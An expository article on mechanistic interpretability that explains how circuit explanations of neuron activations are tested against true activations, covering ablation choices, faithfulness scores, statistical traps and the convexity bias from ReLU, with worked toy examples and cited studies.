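# Systematic error in circuit explanations of neural network activations

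## What a circuit predicts and what it leaves over

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by training. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what those weights do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) takes understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. It divides the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

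The first two steps produce a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections proposed to explain an internal value or a behaviour. For any input, each unit in the network takes a numerical value, its activation. The circuit also implies a value, and comparing the two is a natural way to carry out the third step, though they seldom agree exactly.

### Neurons and transformers

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The total is the *pre-activation* and the function's output is the *activation*. The simplest common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

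Suppose a neuron in an image network responds to cars. Its inputs are a wheel detector with weight 0.8, a window detector with weight 0.5, and a third unit, whose role is unknown, with weight 0.1. The bias is −1. On a photograph where the inputs are 2, 2 and 4, the pre-activation is 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 2.0, and the activation after ReLU is also 2.0. On a photograph of a lawn, where the inputs are 0, 0 and 4, the pre-activation is −0.6 and the activation is 0. These numbers are invented, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a real neuron much like this one in the image model InceptionV1, which responds to wheels low in its field of view and car windows above them.

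Language models are mostly transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts. First come the attention heads, which work in parallel; each one moves information from the streams of some tokens into the stream of another, and computes from the text itself how much weight each source token gets. Then comes a bank of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which treats each token separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their results to it. If h is the stream after a given layer, then

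h(layer n) = h(layer n−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The stream is a sum, so the pre-activation of a neuron in a late layer splits into contributions from every earlier component, and an analyst can read off the size of each. Layer normalisation complicates this in transformers by rescaling the stream before each component reads it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the rescaling factor as fixed for any one input, which preserves the sum, but the factor changes from input to input. A second complication is that many current models have gated neurons, in which a second weighted sum multiplies the first.

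### Circuits, features and superposition

Olah and colleagues introduced a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. One of their examples was the curve detector, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at one orientation. Strong positive weights link it to simpler curve detectors of similar orientation in the layer below, and negative weights link it to those of opposing orientation. They added that this description left over "many smaller weights we don't understand the role of".

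Later work uses the word "circuit" more broadly. In the definition of Barez and colleagues, a node can be a whole attention head or MLP layer as well as a feature. They separate circuits for a capability, which should reproduce a behaviour across a whole dataset, from circuits for a single prompt. This distinction matters for studying error because a single-prompt circuit gives only one discrepancy per activation, and finding a pattern requires testing the same explanation on more prompts. A circuit's boundaries also depend partly on the researcher's choices. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the result depends on how one defines the graph, which variables one intervenes on and how one scores the outcome.

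A *feature* is a direction or unit in the network's activations that researchers take to stand for one thing, such as a curve or the French language. Ideally each neuron would be a feature, but Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons *polysemantic*. They also found that the layer after InceptionV1's car detector had no pure car detector and instead spread the information about cars over neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this *superposition*, which now means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features overlap.

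*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the error caused by overlapping features in the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, as long as at most one of them is on. When both are on, h is 0 and both seem to be absent. If each feature is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the other, this error affects only one input in 400, but it is systematic because it occurs whenever both features are on.

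Researchers dispute whether trained networks really work this way. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Cammarata, one of its original proponents, no longer accepts it as an explanation of the early evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the tangled neurons of InceptionV1 to architectural problems and weak tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model on each run, which raised its prediction loss by 2.9%. Researchers therefore build circuits both from neurons and from learned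 features, and the two kinds of circuit err in somewhat different ways.

Those who prefer learned features get them from a *feature dictionary*, a large set of features that an auxiliary network learns in order to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. There are two main devices. A *sparse autoencoder* takes a list of activations, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original list from the rest. In the standard version described by Barez and colleagues, training minimises

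(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the feature activations),

where λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of features. A *transcoder* has a similar design and a different target. It reads what goes into an MLP layer and must produce what comes out. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed transcoders for circuit work because a feature from a sparse autoencoder usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, and tracing a path through all of them is impractical. A transcoder puts one layer of sparse features in their place.

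A sparse autoencoder redescribes a state of the network, while a transcoder approximates one of its computations. Transcoders are more useful for circuits but also riskier. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports Olah's warning that a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately without using the layer's own mechanism. In both, the sparsity penalty trades accuracy for short lists of features, so some error is there by design.

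### Three ways to get a prediction

The *prediction* is the value of an activation computed from the circuit alone, and researchers have three ways of computing it.

Researchers can run a circuit on its own by *ablating* the components outside it, which means overwriting their activations with reference values. *CircuitKIT* (2026) lists the usual choices: zero, an average, or a resampled value, such as the component's value on another input. Arora and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), hold everything outside the circuit at its average over a dataset and let the rest of the model compute as usual. They use this run to compare final outputs, but it also gives a value for any activation inside the circuit.

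The choice of reference value changes the prediction, even when the circuit stays the same. In the car neuron example, suppose the circuit keeps only wheels and windows, and the true activation on the photograph is 2.0. Setting the third input to zero gives a prediction of 1.6. Using that input's dataset average, 3, gives 1.9, and using its value from another photograph, 1, gives 1.7. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that a component may never be zero in ordinary use, so zeroing it can push the model into states it does not normally reach and produce effects unrelated to the component's role. *CircuitKIT* reports that changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

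The second way is to add up the contributions of learned features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes the arithmetic for transcoders, which is simple. Each feature contributes to a later one its activation on the given input, multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. If two earlier features have activations of 3 and 1, and their fixed connections to a later feature are 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1.5 and −0.2, and the predicted pre-activation is 1.3 before any bias. The sum omits whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which many published circuit graphs include as a separate error node.

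Finally, a researcher can write down a rule for what the unit does and calculate its activations from the rule. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors. They set all the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and reported that the result closely mimicked the original neurons. The rule can also be a sentence. Tigges and colleagues had AI research agents write short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a judge model, which could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating strong activations token by token is harder. On that task, the descriptions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron, so they missed just over a quarter of its effect.

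A circuit's measured error means little unless the reader knows which method produced the prediction, because the methods fail for different reasons. When an analyst runs only the kept parts, those parts still use the network's own weights, so any discrepancy comes from what the ablation overwrote. Summing learned features adds error because the features come from a second network that only approximates the original. A written rule leaves out whatever its author did not notice or could not put into words.

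### The remainder

*Residual error* is the true activation minus the predicted one. It is unrelated to the residual stream. For the car neuron with its third input set to zero, the residual error on the first photograph is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the positive sign means the circuit's prediction was too low.

Measurement noise would explain part of the gap between predicted and measured values in most sciences, but it does not explain the gap between a circuit's prediction and a trained network's activation. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah notes that "There's no recording noise", that every weight is open to view, and that researchers can record exactly the same neurons again. Chatbots can still give different answers to the same question, partly because they usually pick their words by a weighted random draw after the network has done its calculation. The way companies serve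 their models also contributes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the calculation itself uses deterministic operations, but a server handles many requests together. The number of requests varies with the load, and the numerical results vary slightly with it. The passage that Willison (2025) quotes identifies this as the primary cause of the inconsistency. An analyst who fixes the input and the computing set-up gets the same activation every time.

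The true activation is a fixed function of the input, and so is the prediction, apart from any randomness the analyst adds by resampling. The difference between them is therefore also a fixed function of the input. Each discrepancy has a cause in the weights, so when a paper on circuits describes its leftover error as noise, the word can only mean structure that nobody has described.

An error that has causes may still have no short description. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tried to predict the error of a sparse autoencoder on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of earlier components. They could account for at most about 10% of the total error. The rest also has causes, but these may be thousands of tiny, unrelated contributions, which can safely be treated as random for most purposes.

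A systematic error can affect later computation more than a random error of the same size. For example, a later unit might add up 100 neurons, each of which the circuit mispredicts by 0.4. If the errors are randomly positive or negative, they largely cancel and the sum is typically off by about 4, but if they all have the same sign, it is off by 40.

Residual error can also have a pattern when its average is zero. If we fix the car neuron's third input at its mean of 3, the residual error for photographs of cars is 0.1 × (third input − 3). This averages to zero over a typical set of such photographs, but it depends entirely on the third input, so on unfamiliar photographs where that input reaches 20, the prediction will be 1.7 too low. Unlike scattered error, a pattern like this shows where the explanation will break down. It also counts against the explanation, because it shows that the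 neuron does something specific that "wheels plus windows" leaves out. The analyst can use the pattern to look for the missing part.

Even a strongly patterned error may do little to weaken a circuit explanation, because the network may not use the part of the activation that the circuit misses. Judging a circuit therefore requires knowing how large the residual error is compared with the ordinary variation of the activation, how much of that error can be predicted from the input or from the circuit's prediction, and how much the model's behaviour depends on what the circuit leaves out.

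## Measuring the error and testing it for a pattern

The size of a residual error, and any pattern in it, depend on which inputs the analyst tests, which value in the network they compare, what they put in place of the omitted parts and how they summarise the result. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the true activations, rather than before computing anything, can make most circuits look better than they are.

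### Fixing the prediction first

For the car neuron, the three reference values for the omitted input gave predictions of 1.6, 1.9 and 1.7 against a true activation of 2.0. Someone who kept only the closest prediction would report an error of 0.1, but the same reference value might give the worst prediction for the next photograph. Fixing the circuit, the reference values, any fitted constants and the test inputs in advance avoids this problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a procedure of this kind for the Pythia family of language models. The researchers found each circuit on 1,050 prompts, chose how heavily to prune it on 225 others, and scored the result on another 225 that they had not used in either step.

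The test inputs should also cover the same range as the claim. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked an attention head that earlier work on one narrow task had labelled a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may fit the original prompts, but it was wrong in most cases on general text.

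### Where to compare

The error in a circuit's prediction can be measured on a neuron's pre-activation or on its activation, and the results can differ. Suppose the third input to the car neuron is set to zero but is really 4 on every photograph. The predicted pre-activation is then always 0.4 too low. On the lawn, the true pre-activation is −0.6 and the predicted one is −1.0, so ReLU turns both into zero and the error vanishes. On a photograph with a faint wheel and no window, the true pre-activation might be 0.2 and the predicted one −0.2, which leaves an error of 0.2 after ReLU. On a clear photograph of a car, the full 0.4 remains. The error in the activations therefore seems to grow with the activation, although its cause is a constant that the circuit left out. Pre-activations are better for finding this cause, but they include errors on the lawn that the rest of the network never receives,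 so activations are better for judging the consequences.

Errors in individual neurons can cancel further downstream. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum over all its neurons, so if two neurons' explanations err in opposite directions, the layer's output can look right even though both explanations are wrong. The choice of where to measure also affects the size of the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. The proposed explanation is that the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning that the output coordinates lack.

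Comparing only the model's final answer discards the most information. The blog post *how far can observation take us* trains a tiny network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, to compute XOR (an output of 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network is small enough to check every possible subcircuit, and several give the right answer on all four inputs. Their raw outputs differ, but the final step hides this by rounding positive numbers to 1 and negative numbers to 0. Testing on a wider range of inputs did not settle which subcircuit was right. In a version trained without noise, one subcircuit held up better when the inputs were noisy, and another when they were scaled up.

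### What to put in place of the omitted parts

The reference value determines what the circuit has to explain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that replacing an activation with an average or a resampled value removes the information that varies across a dataset and keeps whatever is constant, whereas replacing it with zero removes both. They illustrate this with a small transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so its true mechanism is known. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit can omit this connection under resampling, because the replacement carries the same positions, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Earlier researchers had used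 resampling to search for the circuit and zero ablation to define the correct one, and had concluded that their three search algorithms were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit exactly.

When an analyst holds a neuron's omitted inputs at their dataset means, as with the car neuron's third input, the mean error of the pre-activation over that dataset is zero by construction, so a mean of zero is no evidence for the circuit. The analyst has to look at how the errors vary, or test on different data.

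### Choosing a statistic

Suppose a circuit predicts 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs where the true activations are 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is exactly 1, because the true values increase linearly with the predictions. The residual errors are 1, 2 and 3, and their squares add up to 14. The true values have a mean of 4, and their squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The fraction of variance unexplained is 14/8 = 1.75, so R-squared is 1 − 1.75 = −0.75. Guessing the mean, 4, every time would give an R-squared of 0.

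The two statistics disagree because correlation ignores scale and offset. A line fitted to the true values as a function of the predictions has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2, whereas a perfect circuit would have the same intercept and a slope of 1. The circuit in the example puts the inputs in the right order but predicts half the true activation for each one. Correct ordering may be enough to support the claim that a neuron detects cars, but not the claim that the circuit accounts for the neuron's activation. Some software fits such a line first and reports the R-squared of the fit, which is 1 here, so a reader needs to know which R-squared a paper reports.

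The fitted line also splits the error into parts:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + (slope − 1)² × (variance of the predictions) + (variance around the fitted line).

In the example this is 4 + 0.67 + 0 = 4.67. The first two terms, which make up the whole error here, are the simplest form of systematic error because two constants would remove them. The last term is the error left after the best rescaling. When it is not zero, it may still have a pattern that depends on something other than the prediction.

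A weakness of the fraction of variance unexplained is that its denominator, the variance of the activation, depends on the choice of inputs. If the activation has a variance of 25 on a broad mix of photographs and 2 on photographs of cars alone, a mean squared error of 1 is 4% of the variance on the mix and 50% on the cars. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who compares two circuits has to use the same inputs for both.

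### Tests for a pattern

The simplest test is to plot the residual error against the prediction. With many inputs, it helps to sort them by prediction, divide them into about ten groups, and plot each group's average error and spread. If the averages lie along zero, the direction of the error doesn't depend on the size of the prediction. A flat line above zero points to a missing constant, a tilted line to a wrong scale, and a curve to a nonlinear step that the circuit leaves out or simplifies. If the averages stay at zero but the spread widens, the circuit may lack something that multiplies its prediction.

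A flat plot does not rule out a pattern in the inputs, so the second test regresses the error on them. For the car neuron, a regression run on photographs of cars would recover the omitted third input's weight of 0.1, identifying the missing connection. Candidate inputs can include the activations of omitted units and plain properties of the text or image, such as prompt length. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark used this kind of regression on the error of a sparse autoencoder. With thousands of candidate inputs and only a few hundred examples, though, a regression can fit even random errors perfectly, so the analyst should fit it on one set of examples and measure R-squared on another.

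The third test is whether the same inputs fail repeatedly. An identical rerun gives identical errors, so the analyst has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the prompts that supply the resampled values or the data sample an algorithm used to extract the circuit. If the same inputs have the worst errors each time, the errors come from those inputs and the part of the explanation that stayed fixed.

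Such comparisons need a chance level. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits extracted from different samples were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases for the four larger models. The average accuracy of these circuits was between 88% and 96%, so they would agree 79% to 92% of the time even if their failures were independent. The aggregate figure therefore gives no sign of shared failures, although it could conceal some in particular groups of prompts.

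Wording is one of the first properties to group prompts by. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. A single circuit averaged over both templates would err differently on each, and a plot that pooled the templates could hide this.

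Finally, the analyst should compare the circuit with a trivial baseline. For a single activation, the obvious baseline is its average. For a claimed pattern, the analyst can shuffle the errors among the inputs, repeat the regression many times, and check whether the regression on the unshuffled errors fits better. For a whole circuit, the usual baseline is a random set of connections of the same size. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) made this comparison on single astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The circuits found by the leading search method outperformed random ones only once they included about 100,000 connections, a quarter of the model. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. Every circuit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* outperformed 100 random ones, yet many of their connections were missing when the researchers repeated the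 search on fresh samples.

### Two traps

An analyst studying a neuron naturally looks first at the inputs that activate it most. Selecting inputs this way can make a circuit's error look systematic when it is not. Suppose a circuit predicts 1, 2 or 3, and its error (the true value minus the prediction) is +1 or −1 equally often at each level, perhaps because an omitted unit pushes the activation up on half the inputs and down on the other half. The true values are then 0 or 2, 1 or 3, and 2 or 4. Every input with a true value of 3 or more has an error of +1, so the circuit seems to under-predict strong activations by 1 every time, although its mean error is zero at each predicted value. Every input with a true value of 1 or less has an error of −1.

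This happens because the true value includes the error, so choosing inputs with a high true value favours inputs with a positive error. For the same reason, a plot of error against the true activation slopes upwards whenever a circuit has any error unrelated to its predictions. In this example the slope is 0.6. Plotting the error against the prediction avoids the problem.

Weather forecasters know this as the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that sorting cases by outcome is problematic, while sorting them by forecast is not. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), sorting by outcome makes extreme events look under-predicted even when the forecast is calibrated, which can lead people to blame a good forecaster. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites recent comparisons of weather models that still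 score only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred, and notes that this rewards exaggeration because false alarms aren't penalized. Tuning a circuit on top-activating inputs would reward exaggeration in the same way. An analyst can instead select inputs with high predictions, but should add a random sample to catch inputs where the neuron fires strongly and the circuit predicts no activation.

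Noise in the prediction causes the second trap. Suppose the true activation is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the circuit would predict it exactly, except that resampled values for the omitted parts add +1 or −1 at random. The true values have variance 2/3 and the noise adds 1, so the slope of the true values on the predictions is (2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.4. High predictions tend to be ones that noise pushed up, so the circuit appears to over-predict strong activations and under-predict weak ones even though its scale is correct.

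Averaging the prediction over many resampled values shrinks the noise and moves the slope back towards 1. The analyst can also make two predictions for each input with independent resampling, then divide the slope by the correlation between them. In this example the correlation is 0.4 and the corrected slope is 1. This correction assumes that the noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the true value, which is reasonable for resampling but doubtful for the errors of a feature dictionary.

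### The faithfulness score

Researchers who study a behaviour often skip individual activations and score the circuit at the model's output. The usual measure is the faithfulness score,

F = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty)).

Here m measures performance on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Performance is often a logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus a wrong one's. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to each possible next token. According to *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, a score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's performance relative to the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means that it matches the model. The score can also fall below 0 or exceed 1.

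The formula is easier to judge after some rearrangement:

F = 1 − (m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(empty)).

The second numerator is the residual error at the output, so the score divides that error by the effect of ablating everything. If ablating everything hardly changes the output, a modest error produces a very large score. An error of −0.14 gives F = 1.07 when the denominator is 2, and F = 15 when it is 0.01.

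Wu and Barez measured performance on single exam questions as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question the full model scored −0.04, the empty circuit −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, which gave F = 2.15. On another, F was −1.57. They propose a bounded alternative that takes the absolute value of the ratio in the rearranged formula, caps it at 1, and subtracts the result from 1. Both questions then score 0. The bounded score gives stable averages over many questions and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. But it keeps the same denominator, so a circuit can still score 0 because the model barely responded to the question.

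Wu and colleagues examined such extremes in GPT-2 small. For one prompt, the distance of F from 1 was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger one. Across prompts, the extreme scores occurred where the denominator was near zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there. They conclude that the variation is largely benign and that evaluations should be more lenient towards prompts on which the model's own response is weak. They are right about the size of the error, but a small error can still matter when the model is almost undecided. On the exam question with F = 2.15, the model leaned slightly away from the correct answer, while the circuit leaned towards it.

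The instability is commonly reduced by averaging the numerator and the denominator over all prompts before dividing, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does, but this can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 on two prompts, the model scores 2.0 and 0.1, and the circuit scores 1.6 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is exactly 1, although the circuit is wrong by 0.4 on both prompts. The average of the two separate ratios, 0.8 and 5, is 2.9. Reporting m(C), m(M) and m(empty), along with the spread over prompts, lets readers see whether errors have cancelled or a small denominator has inflated the ratio.

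### How the score moves with the ablation

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how much published scores depended on the method of measurement. Their main case was the best-known circuit in a language model, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small in 2023. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, using a simpler ratio than F with no term for the empty circuit.

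That figure came from replacing the outputs of omitted attention heads with averages at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time. The score fell when they used resampled values instead of averages, or ablated at every position. It rose substantially when they ablated individual connections between components instead of whole heads, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions. This result was awkward because the published circuit was a set of connections at particular positions, so this version best matched the hypothesis. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

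They also found a pattern across inputs. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause, as "John" does in the example, than when it came second. On some individual prompts, it scored in the tens of thousands of percent, as expected for a ratio with a small denominator.

The score with every component ablated also depended on the ablation method. In another of their cases, a model had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When every component was set to its average, accuracy was roughly a third, the same as guessing. With resampled values it was 0%, because the substitute prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which supplied a wrong answer. They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task, and recommended that researchers test a circuit at the same level they specify it and describe the procedure precisely.

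Later work has standardised some of these choices, but results still depend on them. Mueller and colleagues fixed the substitute input for every prompt in their benchmark and measured how far F lies from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is the best score. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 to 0.03. Circuits found with substitute inputs did better than those found with averages, as the researchers expected, because the evaluation also used substitute inputs.

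In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored four IOI circuits for GPT-2 small under three ablations. Wang and colleagues built one of the circuits by hand, and automatic search methods found the others. The third ablation, optimal ablation, uses constants learned to keep the output close to the full model's.

| Circuit | F, averages | F, resampled | F, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
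| Hand-built | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's score is the furthest from 1 under averages and the closest under resampling, while the hand-built circuit drops from second best to worst. EAP-IG's score changes least, but its circuit has 6,498 connections, compared with a few hundred for the other two automatic methods. A circuit can also score well under any of the three and still agree poorly with the model on the prompts that the model gets wrong.

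Which connections an evaluation keeps matters as much as the reference value. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search had rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect of this on the connections shared by the circuits for all the input types it tested. On a task of copying a word sequence, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

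In the same work, the choice of ablation changed a conclusion as well as a score. The researchers extracted separate circuits for rare and common words, and each circuit's distinctive connections helped slightly more on the kind of words it came from. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and it almost disappeared under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence for the larger models because their accuracy fell to near chance. Still, a finding that appears under only one ablation may be an effect of that ablation.

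## Errors from omitted inputs and simplified nonlinear steps

The choice of ablation matters so much because a circuit usually leaves out most of the network, and many small omissions can add up to a large error. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs outside the circuit, each with a weight of 0.01 and an average activation of 0.2. On average, each contributes 0.002 to the pre-activation and together they contribute 2.0, as much as the car neuron's entire pre-activation on the first photograph. Setting these inputs to zero will under-predict the pre-activation by about 2.0 on a typical input. If half of the weights were −0.01, the contributions would cancel on average and the error would have no consistent sign.

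This error appears as a constant gap between the true and predicted pre-activations. Replacing the zeros with dataset averages should close the gap, which would confirm the cause. The repair adds one constant. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that holding a neuron's output at a fixed value is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adjusting the biases in the next layer.

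Holding the weak inputs at their averages still leaves a systematic error when they vary along with the inputs the circuit keeps. For example, if the omitted inputs tend to contribute 0.3 more whenever the kept inputs contribute 1 more than usual, a line fitted to the true pre-activations as a function of the predictions will have a slope of 1.3. Because the analyst can read every weight, they can easily compute the omitted contribution on each example and regress it on the kept contribution. A slope of 0.3 in that regression explains why the fitted line's slope exceeds 1.

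### The convexity bias

If the omitted inputs are unrelated to the kept ones and the analyst sets each omitted input to its average, the predicted pre-activation is right on average for any given values of the kept inputs. The predicted activation can still be too low on average, because the neuron applies ReLU to each pre-activation separately, whereas the circuit applies it once, to their average.

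The proof is short. ReLU(x) is never less than x and never less than 0. Its average over many inputs is therefore at least the average of x and also at least 0, which means that

average of ReLU(x) ≥ ReLU(average of x).

The same holds for every convex function, one whose graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. This result is called Jensen's inequality, and the difference between its two sides is the Jensen gap. For ReLU, the gap is zero if all the values of x lie on the same side of zero, because ReLU is a straight line on each side. There is a gap only when the omitted inputs move the neuron across its threshold on some inputs but not on others.

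In a hypothetical example, a neuron has the pre-activation 2f − g − 0.5, where g is 1 on one input in five and 0 otherwise, independently of f. The circuit keeps f but omits g, replacing it with its average of 0.2, so it predicts ReLU(2f − 0.7).

| f | Predicted pre-activation | Predicted activation | True mean activation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
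| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

At f = 0.3, the neuron's activation is 0.1 on the 80% of inputs where g is off and 0 on the rest. The circuit always predicts 0, so its errors are small but never negative. At f = 1, the individual errors are larger, +0.2 when g is off and −0.8 when it is on, but they average to zero.

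No constant value of g gives the right mean activation at every value of f. The analyst would have to set g to 0.02 to get 0.08 at f = 0.3, and to 0.2 to get 1.3 at f = 1. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes more generally that a component's average is the best constant to replace it with, measured by squared error, if the rest of the computation is linear in that component, but can be arbitrarily poor otherwise. It proposes searching for the constant that gives the lowest loss. This reduces the total error, but the remaining errors can still have a pattern, as the example shows.

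A circuit that omits many weak and roughly independent inputs is easier to analyse, because their sum approximately follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Let m be the predicted pre-activation and σ the standard deviation of the omitted sum. The true mean activation is then

m × Φ(m/σ) + σ × φ(m/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. At the threshold, m is 0 and the formula gives σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, whereas the circuit predicts 0. The gap falls to about 0.08σ when m is one standard deviation from the threshold in either direction, and to less than 0.01σ at two. These figures are also illustrative, since the inputs to a real neuron need not follow a bell curve.

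Weak inputs with mixed signs can cancel in the average, but their variances still add. If the 1,000 weak inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.004, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.13, and the gap at the threshold is only 0.05. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum is ten times larger and the gap is 0.5. Omitting them may therefore be harmless or serious depending on how much they vary together, which the analyst can measure directly.

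In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) corrected for this bias across whole networks. They estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it, by carrying estimates of the mean and variance of the activations from layer to layer. At each neuron, they averaged the nonlinear function over a Gaussian instead of applying it to the mean. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best versions were more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Without two adjustments that improve the treatment of variances and their higher-order counterparts, the estimates were much worse and no longer competitive with sampling. The networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs, so the result supports the arithmetic but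 doesn't show how large the bias is in trained models.

A circuit analyst can use the same correction. In the example with f = 0.3, g has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the Gaussian formula gives 0.11. This is higher than the true value of 0.08 because g takes only two values, but it is closer than the circuit's prediction of 0.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict in later layers. *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (2019) applies the inequality layer by layer to networks with missing inputs and finds that the average final activation is at least the value obtained by passing averages through every layer. The proof assumes that the weights are independent of the inputs. In a trained network, a negative weight reverses the error, so a circuit that under-predicts one neuron will tend to over-predict a second neuron that the first inhibits.

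The direction of the error also depends on the nonlinear function. Tanh, an S-shaped function, is concave above zero, so the same substitution over-predicts there. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is convex only between about −1.4 and 1.4 and slightly concave outside that range, so the substitution under-predicts around zero and over-predicts much more weakly far from it. *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025), a paper on removing noise from computer-generated images, describes bounds on the Jensen gap that shrink when the inputs vary less or the function is closer to a straight line around their mean.

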